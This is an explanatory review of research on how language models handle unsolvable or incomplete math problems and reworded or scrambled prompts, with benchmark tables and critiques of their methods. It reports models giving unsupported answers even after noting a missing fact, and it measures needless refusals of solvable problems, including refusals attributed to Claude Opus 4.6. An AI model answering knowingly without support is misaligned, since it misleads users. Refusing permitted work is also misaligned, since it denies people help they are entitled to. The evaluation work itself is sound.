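Accuracy is undefined for an unsolvable problem because no number is correct. Grading with the base problem's answer key would count 21 as correct even though a model can't support that answer without the bag size. A grader that takes the last number in a response would record "the bag size is missing, so I can't subtract the 3" as an answer of 3.

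A useful test includes solvable and unsolvable problems and records whether the model answered or abstained:

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable** | Right or wrong answer | Needless refusal |
| **Unsolvable** | Unsupported answer | Correct abstention |

Suppose three invented models each receive 100 solvable problems and an unsolvable variant of each one:

| Model | Unsolvable, abstains | Solvable, abstains | Solvable, correct |
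|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Abstains selectively | 70 | 5 | 91 |

Abstention recall, the share of unsolvable problems on which a model abstains, is 100% for the model that always abstains, even though that model is useless. Abstention precision, the share of abstentions that are correct, reveals the problem. It is 50% for the model that always abstains and 93% for the selective model, which has a recall of 70%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.67 for the model that always abstains and 0.80 for the selective model.

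Precision depends on the mix of problems, though. If the selective model were given 1,000 solvable problems for every 100 unsolvable ones, it would needlessly refuse 50 of the solvable ones, and its precision would fall to 58%. Most people probably ask far more solvable questions than unsolvable ones, so a benchmark with equal numbers makes precision look better than it would be in use. If a paper reports the abstention rates on both kinds of problem, readers can calculate the precision for any mix.

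### Longer responses and fewer abstentions

In April 2025, Fan and colleagues published both rates for ordinary and reasoning models. GPT-4o graded the responses and counted an abstention only if the model pointed out the missing premise and then declined to answer or asked for more information. These are some of the results on the 582 GSM8K pairs:

| Model | Abstains, unsolvable | Abstains, solvable | Tokens, unsolvable | Tokens, solvable |
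|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The ordinary models wrote slightly less when a fact was missing than they did on solvable problems. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about two and a half times as much, and o3-mini nearly four times as much. Much of the extra text expressed hesitation. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response on the unsolvable problems and about four times on the solvable ones.

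The abstract concludes that ordinary models do much better than reasoning models on such problems, but o1 had the highest abstention rate in the table. Comparing models from different developers also leaves open whether reasoning training caused the difference. The best evidence in the study comes from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that its developers made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It abstained on 16.0% of the unsolvable GSM8K problems, 28 points less than the model it came from, and on 57.0% of the mismatched stories and questions, against 98.3%. These differences are far too large to be noise. On the MATH problems, both models abstained on 15.4%, but that is only eight problems. (The percentages for this set fit a total of 52, not the 58 that the paper gives.)

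The models very rarely refused solvable problems on GSM8K, so general caution doesn't explain the higher abstention rates on that dataset. On MATH, higher rates sometimes do reflect general caution. Gemma-2-27B, an ordinary model from Google, had the highest rate on MATH, abstaining on 20 of the unsolvable problems, but it also refused six solvable ones.

### Reasoning models compared with the models they came from

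AbstentionBench, which appeared in June 2025, covers much more than mathematics. Its 20 datasets also include questions with false premises, questions about unknown or recently changed facts, and medical questions without the patient's details. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers had trained them. These are averages over the datasets:

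| Model | Accuracy, answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | 80% | 43% |

Both reasoning models gained accuracy, but their abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 points. The abstract's figure for how much reasoning training degrades abstention, "by 24% on average", is the mean of these two drops, so it is in percentage points (the mean relative drop is about 35%). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also points out that the figure comes from only two pairs. o1 reached 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Size made little difference among the ordinary models, as Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

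The test procedure may have exaggerated the drop for s1.1-32B. The team appended "Final Answer:" after the model's chain of thought, which probably encourages a model to answer. But Fan and colleagues also found a 28-point drop for the same pair on GSM8K, using different problems and a different judge, so this prompt is unlikely to be the main explanation.

AbstentionBench used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as its judge. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Its prompt included the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain. This could bias the judge towards that label and make every model look better than it is, though it should affect both models in a pair similarly.

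On GSM8K questions with missing facts, o1 abstained about 95% of the time in AbstentionBench and Llama 3.1 8B abstained 91% of the time, but o1 scored only 55.7% in the test by Fan and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from how much text was deleted, since a question without any story is obviously incomplete. AbstentionBench also counts as abstentions any responses that express uncertainty or answer with caveats. A model that notes the missing bag size, assumes 12 rolls and answers 45 could therefore pass AbstentionBench but fail the test by Fan and colleagues. As with Math-RoB's deletions, a separate category for stated assumptions would make the results more informative.

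### Choosing the question to ask

In conversation, a model can do better than abstain by asking for the missing fact. QuestBench, from March 2025, tests whether models can choose the right question. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many are left. The answer is y = x₀ − x₁, where x₀ is the number she had and x₁ the number she ate. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or ask nothing, and only the first is correct.

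The benchmark has word problems based on GSM8K, the same problems written as equations, logic puzzles about a person's properties, and planning problems with stacked blocks. These are accuracies without solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Word problems | Equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91.3% | 98.0% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.7% | 96.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
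| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.3% | 94.7% | 30.1% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.8% | 96.7% | 27.4% | 24.5% |

The high scores on word problems overstate how well these models recognise gaps. Every word problem in this part of the benchmark lacks a fact, so a model that always requests one loses no points for needless requests. The list of options also suggests what might be missing. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues mixed solvable and unsolvable problems and told the models to answer or respond "not sure". On the word problems, the F1 scores for "not sure" were 61 out of 100 for GPT-4o, 60 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Random choice would score 50. Gemini could usually name the missing fact when the prompt asked which fact to request, but often failed to abstain without that help.

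Four solved examples in the prompt raised the scores to 83 for GPT-4o, 86 for Claude and 50 for Gemini. The examples supply no missing facts, so GPT-4o and Claude must have failed at least partly because they didn't use an ability they have. The planning problems were much harder. "Not sure" was the right answer to about 42% of them, but without solved examples the three models chose it in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases.

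Li and colleagues conclude that asking the right question can be harder than solving the problem. They restored the missing fact, kept only the problems that a model could then solve, and found that its accuracy at choosing questions in the logic puzzles hardly changed. However, the answers to these puzzles are either true or false, and a puzzle was kept if the model solved any one of several restored versions. Even for the small Gemma 2 2B, 1,101 of 1,150 puzzles remained, and a filter that removes so few can't separate the two abilities well. The planning problems support the conclusion better because their filter is stricter, requiring a model to produce a whole plan. GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing questions for these problems rose from 24.5% to 33.4% after filtering, so it still chose the wrong question for two-thirds of the problems it could solve.

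### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may give an unsupported answer because it failed to detect that a fact was missing, or because it detected this and answered anyway. Fan and colleagues looked for the second case by splitting chains of thought into steps and asking GPT-4o whether each step expressed doubt that the problem was solvable. On the GSM8K problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its responses and s1.1-32B in all of them. The first doubt came on average around the second step, in responses of about 54 steps for DeepSeek-R1 and 80 for s1.1-32B. Yet both models abstained on only about 16% of the problems.

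These rates may be too high, because reasoning models often write things like "wait, is that right?" on problems they go on to solve. A judge that mistook such remarks for doubts about solvability would find doubt in almost every response. Running the same analysis on the solvable versions of the problems would show how often this happens.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different balance using a stricter measure in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They counted detection only if the chain of thought explicitly recognised a missing or ambiguous condition. Their questions came from Fan and colleagues' test sets and from AbstentionBench's mathematics, history, science and medicine sets.

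| Model | Detected the gap | Abstained | Detected it but answered | Did not detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |

By this count, the DeepSeek model detected the gap but answered anyway in a third of its failures, and Qwen3 did so in 40%. In most failures, the models did not detect the gap. The questions were more varied than in the earlier analysis, which may explain part of the difference. But the claim that models almost always detect a missing fact clearly depends on how readily the judge counts doubt as detection.

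*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits the cases in which models detect a missing fact and answer anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found in September 2026 that, when models identified missing information, they needed at most about the first quarter of the chain of thought to do so, so the rest was probably unnecessary.

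Their study also shows that the difference between reasoning and ordinary models persists in newer families. They tested reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, on 1,000 questions from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. All the reasoning models abstained correctly less often than they answered correctly. In four of the six families, the ordinary versions showed the opposite pattern. These models are all open-weight and fairly small, so the results don't show how the largest commercial models of 2026 behave. In a preliminary comparison in May 2026, Gu and colleagues tested both open and closed models and found abstention rates of only 18.6% to 41.4%.

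### Training that rewards only an answer

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and receives a score for each, could explain why models answer these problems instead of abstaining. Developers of reasoning models often use what Wang and colleagues call a verifiable reward, where a short program checks the outcome and usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a problem has probability s of being solvable, and that the model has probability c of solving it if it is. The average reward is then s × c for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is worthwhile even when the chance of being right is tiny. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* similarly argues that such training selects against partial answers and honest failures.

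Direct evidence that training with verifiable rewards makes models abstain less is weaker than the argument for it. The developers of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, released a copy after each stage of training, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies. The verifiable-reward stage lowered average abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion one. These drops are much smaller than the 20 and 28 points that the two reasoning models lost. On questions with missing context, recall fell sharply at an earlier stage, when the models learned from example responses. Kirichenko's team suspects that those examples contained too few incomplete questions.

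Imitation may matter more in the two reasoning models, because both learned from written solutions and not directly from a reward. Fan and colleagues propose that reward training without adequate limits on length teaches models to reconsider endlessly, and that other models learn the habit from the resulting text. To test the second step, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to the formulas with undefined letters. Afterwards, the model wrote much longer responses to GSM8K problems and abstained less. But DeepSeek-R1 had abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all the training examples were presumably answers to unsolvable problems. The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer such problems from only 50 examples, but not that missing length limits caused the habit.

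### Repairs and needless refusals

The easiest fix is to add an instruction. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told models to admit when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification of incomplete questions. The prompt raised abstention recall in ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. They doubt that it improves the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty, but the gain may be enough for someone deploying a model.

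Gu and colleagues compared two kinds of retraining with a prompt that told the model to check first that it had all the necessary information, and otherwise to answer as briefly as possible. The simpler retraining used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, 0 for a wrong or unsupported answer, and −1 for a needless refusal. In the notation above, answering still has an expected reward of s × c, but abstaining now has an expected reward of (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s. Abstaining is better whenever s is below 1/(2 + c). For a model that solves 90% of solvable problems, abstaining is better once the chance of a missing fact exceeds about 66%.

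The paper's main method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model write a verdict on whether the problem is answerable before it starts to solve it. If the model judges the problem unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. The model first learns this format from about 1,100 examples, then goes through reinforcement learning that also rewards consistency between the verdict and the response.

| Model and method | Unsolvable, abstains | Solvable, abstains | Solvable, correct |
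|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, unchanged | 21.1% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3, prompt | 65.8% | 1.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3, simple retraining | 63.6% | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 18.6% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 52.7% | 0.4% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek, simple retraining | 52.7% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 86.8% |

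The prompt alone tripled Qwen3's abstention rate, so the low rates of unchanged models are partly due to what users ask for. It also lowered Qwen3's accuracy on solvable problems by 3.5 points, although the model refused only 1.2% of them. The instruction to be brief may have caused the other errors. With Judge-Then-Solve, the whole loss in accuracy comes from refusing solvable problems.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how often people ask unsolvable questions. If a share u of questions is unsolvable, the share a model responds to properly is (1 − u) × C + u × R, where C is its accuracy on solvable questions and R is its abstention rate on unsolvable ones. For Qwen3, simple retraining beats the unchanged model once u exceeds about 3%, and Judge-Then-Solve beats it once u exceeds about 7%. Judge-Then-Solve beats simple retraining only when u exceeds about 23%, or about 9% for the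 DeepSeek model. The calculation treats an unsupported answer as no worse than a lost correct answer. In medicine, which Gu and colleagues have in mind, an unsupported answer can do far more harm, so the thresholds would be lower. The thresholds are approximate because the team ran each training configuration only once.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether a fact was missing. Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters then abstained correctly 14.7% more often on average and wrote 44% shorter chains of thought, while largely keeping their accuracy on answerable questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, a much higher share than among most users' questions. The models were tested on new questions from the same two benchmarks used in training, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of incomplete question.

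## Reworded instructions and problem statements

Rewording a problem or adding a typing error or a stray quotation mark should not change a model's response, although deleting a needed fact should. Research measuring format sensitivity largely goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that changing the capitals, spaces or separators in a prompt can significantly affect performance. Later studies test many other edits and find that heavy typing errors lower even strong models' scores by several points, while paraphrases have very little effect on most recent models. Failure rates are much higher when a program keeps rewriting a problem until the model gets it wrong.

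### Fourteen edits that should change nothing

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied 14 edits to existing benchmarks. The examples here use the question about Nadia's rolls:

| Group | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, split words, merged words, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces | "How mnay rolls deos she have left?" |
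| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | The question between two rows of quotation marks |
| Additions | A persona or an emotional appeal | "Please get this right, it matters to me" after the question |
| Paraphrase | New words, new syntax or free rewording, all by GPT-4o | "What number of rolls remains?" |

The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks. MathQA and LogiQA test reasoning, MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA mostly test knowledge, and GPQA's graduate-level science questions need both. The models had to answer with a letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. These are the drops for five of the eight models, in percentage points:

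| Model | Word-level | Padding | Additions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the drop from the most damaging edit in its group, so typical losses are smaller. For example, Claude's average drop under three of the word-level edits was 2.8 points. Because the scores are noisy, picking the worst of several also produces a small drop even when no edit has any effect, which could explain the paraphrase losses below 1 point.

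By default, the word-level edits give each word a 50% chance of typos, and splitting and merging each affect about 30% of words. Few people make that many errors, so these drops are probably larger than ordinary users would see.

The loss of up to about 21% reported in the abstract is the padding result for Llama-3.1-8B, and it is uncertain. A breakdown by individual edit puts this model's largest average loss from padding at 4.4 points. For Qwen3-32B, the breakdown gives 10.7 points, but the main table gives 5.4. The main table averages worst cases, and that average can't be smaller than the largest average loss for a single edit, so the two tables can't describe the same runs.

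A chain of thought barely improved Claude's robustness to the three word-level edits. It raised accuracy on the unedited questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the drop under the edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points, but the edits still increased the number of errors by about a third, as they did without it.

### Separating wording from difficulty

Because gains and losses cancel in the drop, Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the scores into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings on which a model answers question i correctly, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all questions. Then:

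p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is large when some questions are always easy and others always hard. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

A hypothetical model that always solves 60 out of 100 questions, and solves each of the other 40 in half of its wordings, has an accuracy of 80%. The total variance is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The wording term is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, so the brittleness score is 0.10/0.16, or 63%. A model that always solved the same 80 questions would have the same accuracy but a score of zero.

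Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares, called brittleness scores, are easier to interpret as churn, the share of questions on which a model switches between right and wrong when the wording changes. The expected churn between two randomly chosen wordings is twice the variance due to wording. It is 24% for a model with 60% accuracy and a brittleness score of one half, and 8% for a model with 80% accuracy and a score of one quarter. Each wording had only one run, so the scores also include any random variation between runs, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper bounds.

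On both reasoning benchmarks, MathQA and LogiQA, difficulty accounted for most of the variance. Among the knowledge benchmarks, wording dominated on MMLU and difficulty dominated on ARC and TruthfulQA. Wording also dominated on GPQA. The team suggests that models have reached similar competence on MMLU and GPQA, which leaves wording as the main difference between them. This is plausible for MMLU, but small models that answer GPQA with a single letter are probably often guessing, so any edit can change their answers.

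These results don't show that reasoning is robust to rewording. A low brittleness score can mean that many questions are too hard however they are worded, and choosing a letter is a different task from writing out a solution to a word problem.

### When a ranking counts as changed

A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but one swap between neighbours counts as a change, and several of these models were nearly tied. On the unedited benchmarks, the three smaller models had average scores within 2 points of each other and the three larger ones within 4. Padding with line breaks disturbed the order most, with an average rank correlation of 0.63 when the prompt contained no solved examples, compared with 0.82 for typos.

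Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and found that the ranking of 34 models stayed largely stable, with Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. τ is 1 minus twice the share of model pairs whose order reverses. The 34 models form 561 pairs, so 28 pairs can reverse before τ falls below 0.9. If there were only six models, and so 15 pairs, a single reversal would lower τ to 0.87.

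The two findings are therefore compatible. Paraphrasing rarely moves a weak model past a strong one, and the models Lunardi and colleagues tested ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy. But a lead of a point or two between similar models can easily depend on the wording.

### More paraphrases, fewer consistent answers

Lunardi's team had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question. Across the six wordings, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions on average, and the share with a single consistent answer fell with each added paraphrase. That share can't rise, because another wording can add a new answer but can't remove an earlier one, so only the size of the fall is informative about the models. Consistency alone is a poor measure of quality, since some of the weakest models were very consistent but nearly always scored at chance level.

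Average accuracy fell from about 59% on the original questions to 54% on the paraphrases. The paraphrasing prompt may have caused some of this drop, because it told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the model must choose the continuation of an unfinished passage. If the paraphrase already finishes the passage, the correct option may no longer fit. The study's evidence for the quality of its paraphrases is mainly indirect, such as equal average accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases, and it leaves manual checks to future work. The study also excluded GSM8K and MATH.

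Studies disagree about which kind of rewording does more harm. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that replacing words lowers scores consistently, while changing the syntax does not. In Brittlebench, all eight models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points lower on paraphrases with new syntax than on those with new words. The open-weight models mostly scored higher on either kind of paraphrase than on the original text. GPT-4o may have made the questions clearer as it rewrote them, which a program that swaps in synonyms would not do.

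Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, found that averages over different kinds of paraphrase can hide opposite effects. On a test of social bias, a more formal style raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 1.9% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%, but the average change over five kinds of paraphrase was only −0.1%. Synonyms did not always do harm, as they raised Falcon-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU by 6%. (These are relative changes.)

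### Checking that the meaning survived

If a rewording changes the correct answer, a response scored as a failure may be right. To test how often this happens, Chataigner and colleagues had annotators judge whether each of 4,452 paraphrases followed its instruction, sounded natural and kept the meaning. The table shows the annotators' agreement on paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, measured as Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automatic filter also screened the paraphrases, and the last column gives the share of those it accepted that the annotators also considered valid.

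| Paraphrase | Agreement between people | Accepted by filter and valid |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.76 and 0.92 | 89% |
| Formal style | 0.79 and 0.75 | 93% |
| African American English | 0.45 and 0.59 | 83% |
| Synonyms | 0.23 and 0.16 | 67% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 0.51 and 0.33 | 43% |

People rarely agreed about synonyms, though many of their disagreements were about naturalness rather than meaning. A consistent loss from word substitution could therefore partly reflect poor substitutes. The same caution applies to one of the largest effects in the study, a fall of nearly 12% for Gemma3-12B on MMLU's abstract algebra questions, because it came from switching between active and passive voice, the type of rewording for which the filter worked worst.

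Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of Brittlebench's variants keep all the crucial information. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 variants made with the four riskiest word-level edits, and it flagged only five. In one kind of failure, the edit broke up the phrase "greater than". But GPT-5 disagreed with three human experts on 6% of a smaller sample that they labelled. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, the experts must have found damage in roughly 6% of the variants. If Claude, which normally scores 79%, had to guess among four options on those questions, it would lose about 3 points, so damaged questions could explain a sizeable part of the word-level drops.

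The team also reports that the original and edited texts have an average embedding similarity of 0.96. This is weak evidence that the edits preserved meaning, because very similar texts can still differ in the one word or number that determines the answer. For math problems, a better check is to have people or a strong model solve the reworded problem without seeing the original. A different answer would suggest that the meaning changed. Translating both versions into equations, as QuestBench did for its missing facts, would be even stricter.

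### Rewriting a problem until the model fails

Brittlebench applies the same edits to every model. MaSTer, short for Math Stress Tester, instead searches for a wording that defeats one particular model. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, which appeared at a conference in July 2026, start with a problem that the model solves and proceed as follows:

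1. A second language model, the rewriter, rewords the problem and tries to keep its meaning.
2. The tested model answers the new version.
3. A verifier, also a language model, checks whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the answer is wrong.
4. If both are true, the search stops and the problem counts as failed. Otherwise the rewriter sees the result and tries again.

Five such searches run in parallel with three rounds each, so a model must survive up to 15 rewrites. The table gives the percentage of initially solved problems on which it failed:

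| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU, computer science | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94.0 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.3 | 86.1 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64.0 | 79.5 | 31.9 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.7 | 62.7 | 34.1 | 66.3 |

Failure rates were mostly higher in mathematics than on the two question sets that rely more on knowledge, possibly because a long calculation offers more chances for a mistake. The larger Qwen2.5-72B failed on 27% of its GSM8K problems, or 29% when GPT-4o reworded them.

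Few of these failures occurred because the rewording changed the problem's meaning. Three annotators examined 120 of them and confirmed 117. However, the rewriter often does more than paraphrase. In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The rewriter added a $10 vase and told the model to ignore its cost. Llama-3-8B correctly calculated $64 for the glasses but then added the vase, the familiar error of using irrelevant numbers. The DeepSeek model calculated as if each glass were 40% cheaper than the one before, an error unrelated to the vase.

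### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case robustness is a model's accuracy on a typical rewording. Worst-case robustness is the share of problems that it solves in every rewording tried. Cao, Cai and colleagues argued in 2024 that the worst case is the more informative of the two because it gives a lower bound on a model's ability. But the bound depends on how long one searches. If a model errs on each rewrite independently with probability q, it fails at least once in n rewrites with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

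| Errors per rewrite | At least one failure in 15 | At least one failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 26% | 64% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |

A model that answers 95% of rewordings correctly would therefore fail more than half of MaSTer's tests. Qwen2.5-72B's failure rate of 29% corresponds to an error rate of 2.3% per rewrite, which is lower than its 4.7% error rate on the ordinary GSM8K problems. The formula is approximate, because some problems are harder than others and the rewriter learns from its failed attempts. But the failure rate did rise when the search allowed up to 50 rewrites per problem, from 64% to 88% for Llama-3-8B and from 78% to 97% for Gemma-2-2B.

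Hou and colleagues ran a useful control in which two models answered the unchanged problem as often as MaSTer had tested them:

| Model and benchmark | Failed, same text repeated | Failed, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% |

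Rewriting had an effect of its own, adding 11 to 26 points, but repetition alone produced 64% to 88% as many failures as rewriting did. The comparison is slightly unfair to MaSTer because the repeated runs used random sampling and the main experiment did not. It still shows that these models had solved many of the problems unreliably to begin with. When the team retested the two models five times on wordings that had previously led to wrong answers, the models answered 41% to 54% correctly, so most of these wordings do not cause failure every time.

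The strongest model in the study, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, fell from 87% to 67% on AIME 2025 (from 26 of 30 problems to 20) with GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier. The repeated-text control covered only the two small models, so it is again unclear how many of the six additional failures would have occurred without rewriting.

A person who asks a question once needs the average-case figure. The worst case matters more when someone is looking for a wording that fails, or when a system answers the same question so often that even rare errors will occur. A worst-case score means little without the number of attempts, and models can be compared fairly only if that number is the same. When Hou and colleagues equalised the attempts, GSM-Plus, a fixed set of GSM8K variants made with human help, revealed failures on 84% of the DeepSeek model's problems, compared with 62% for MaSTer.

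### Training on the failures

Hou and colleagues also used MaSTer's rewrites as training data. They generated variants of GSM8K's training problems, had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solve them and kept 3,678 with correct solutions. After ordinary fine-tuning on these solutions, Llama-3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.0% to 50.7%. A second method, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered the rate only to 59.7%, a drop that could be chance with 300 test problems.

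By the formula for independent errors, the first result corresponds to a fall in the error rate per rewrite from 6.6% to 4.6%. For half of the problems, a search of 15 rewrites still found at least one that the model got wrong. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The training solutions came from a much stronger model, so Llama-3-8B may have become better at mathematics in general rather than more robust to rewording. One could test this by training another copy on the same number of unaltered GSM8K problems, again with solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and running the same search on both copies.

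## The Robust Reasoning Benchmark: rewritten competition problems

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* disguises the text of problems more heavily than paraphrases or typing errors do, so a model must reconstruct each problem before it can solve it. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published the first version in March 2026, with 14 transformations of problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The latest version has 13 transformations and adds AIME 2025. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while some open-weight reasoning models failed every problem under some transformations. It is debatable whether these are failures of reasoning, because many transformations mainly test whether a model can put scrambled text back in order.

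### Thirteen reversible transformations

A program applies each transformation without changing the problem's numbers, logic or answer, and a second program confirms that it can recover the original text. The prompt gives the decoding rule and tells the model to reconstruct the problem first and then solve it. Only the double negatives come without a rule. The examples here again use Nadia's rolls:

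| Group | Transformations | Example | Work before the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted words | Double negatives, opposites, wrappers | "Nadia sells 4 bags", where "sells" means "buys" | Look up each replaced term |
| Two interleaved problems | By line, word or character | "Nadia A buys train 4 leaves bags at" | Pick out problem A and ignore problem B |
| Reversed order | Sentences, words, or the characters in each word | "aidaN syub 4 sgab" | Restore the order |
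| Text in a shape | Zigzag, rectangle, horizontal snake, vertical snake | Shown below | Follow a path one character at a time |

Substitutions need the least decoding. In the paper's example, a problem that begins "Let p be the least prime number" becomes "Forbid p be the most antiprime", and the prompt includes a list of definitions. Wrappers are easy to misread because they resemble ordinary notation. The expression p² becomes 7(p)^9(2), which a mathematician would normally read as 7p¹⁸. A model that overlooks the definitions solves a different problem, as it does when it ignores a redefined operator in Math-RoB or MatheMagic.

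The two snakes require much more work. Here is "Each bag has 6 rolls" in both forms, with a dot for each space:

| Horizontal snake | Vertical snake |
|---|---|
| Each· | Eg·ro |
| h·gab | aah·l |
| as·6· | cba6l |
| sllor | h·s·s |

The horizontal snake runs right along the first row and left along the second. It keeps whole words together, though half of the rows are backwards. The vertical snake runs down the first column and up the second, which puts neighbouring letters on different lines. Because a language model reads tokens rather than letters, it has to spell out the unfamiliar fragments of the scrambled text and recombine them.

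Reversing characters can also create a code that computers interpret as a backspace, which would silently delete part of the problem. Golikov's team removed such codes in advance and cleaned the unaltered problems the same way, so the cleaning can't explain a difference between the altered and unaltered problems.

### Small losses and complete failures

The team tested three commercial models and five open-weight ones, all of them reasoning models. The text gives average losses over the 13 transformations for five of the eight:

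| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, attributed to refusals |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

In the abstract, the largest average loss among the open-weight models is slightly higher, at 54%. The text does not specify whether these losses are relative or in percentage points. The abstract also reports losses of up to 100% on single transformations, which suggests they are relative, since a model can lose 100 percentage points only if it starts with a perfect score.

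All the models did fairly well when words were substituted. The open-weight models did much worse when the text was reversed or arranged in a shape. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell to 0% on tasks that separate the characters of each word, such as zigzag text and interleaving by character. Nemotron-7B scored 0% on text written around a rectangle.

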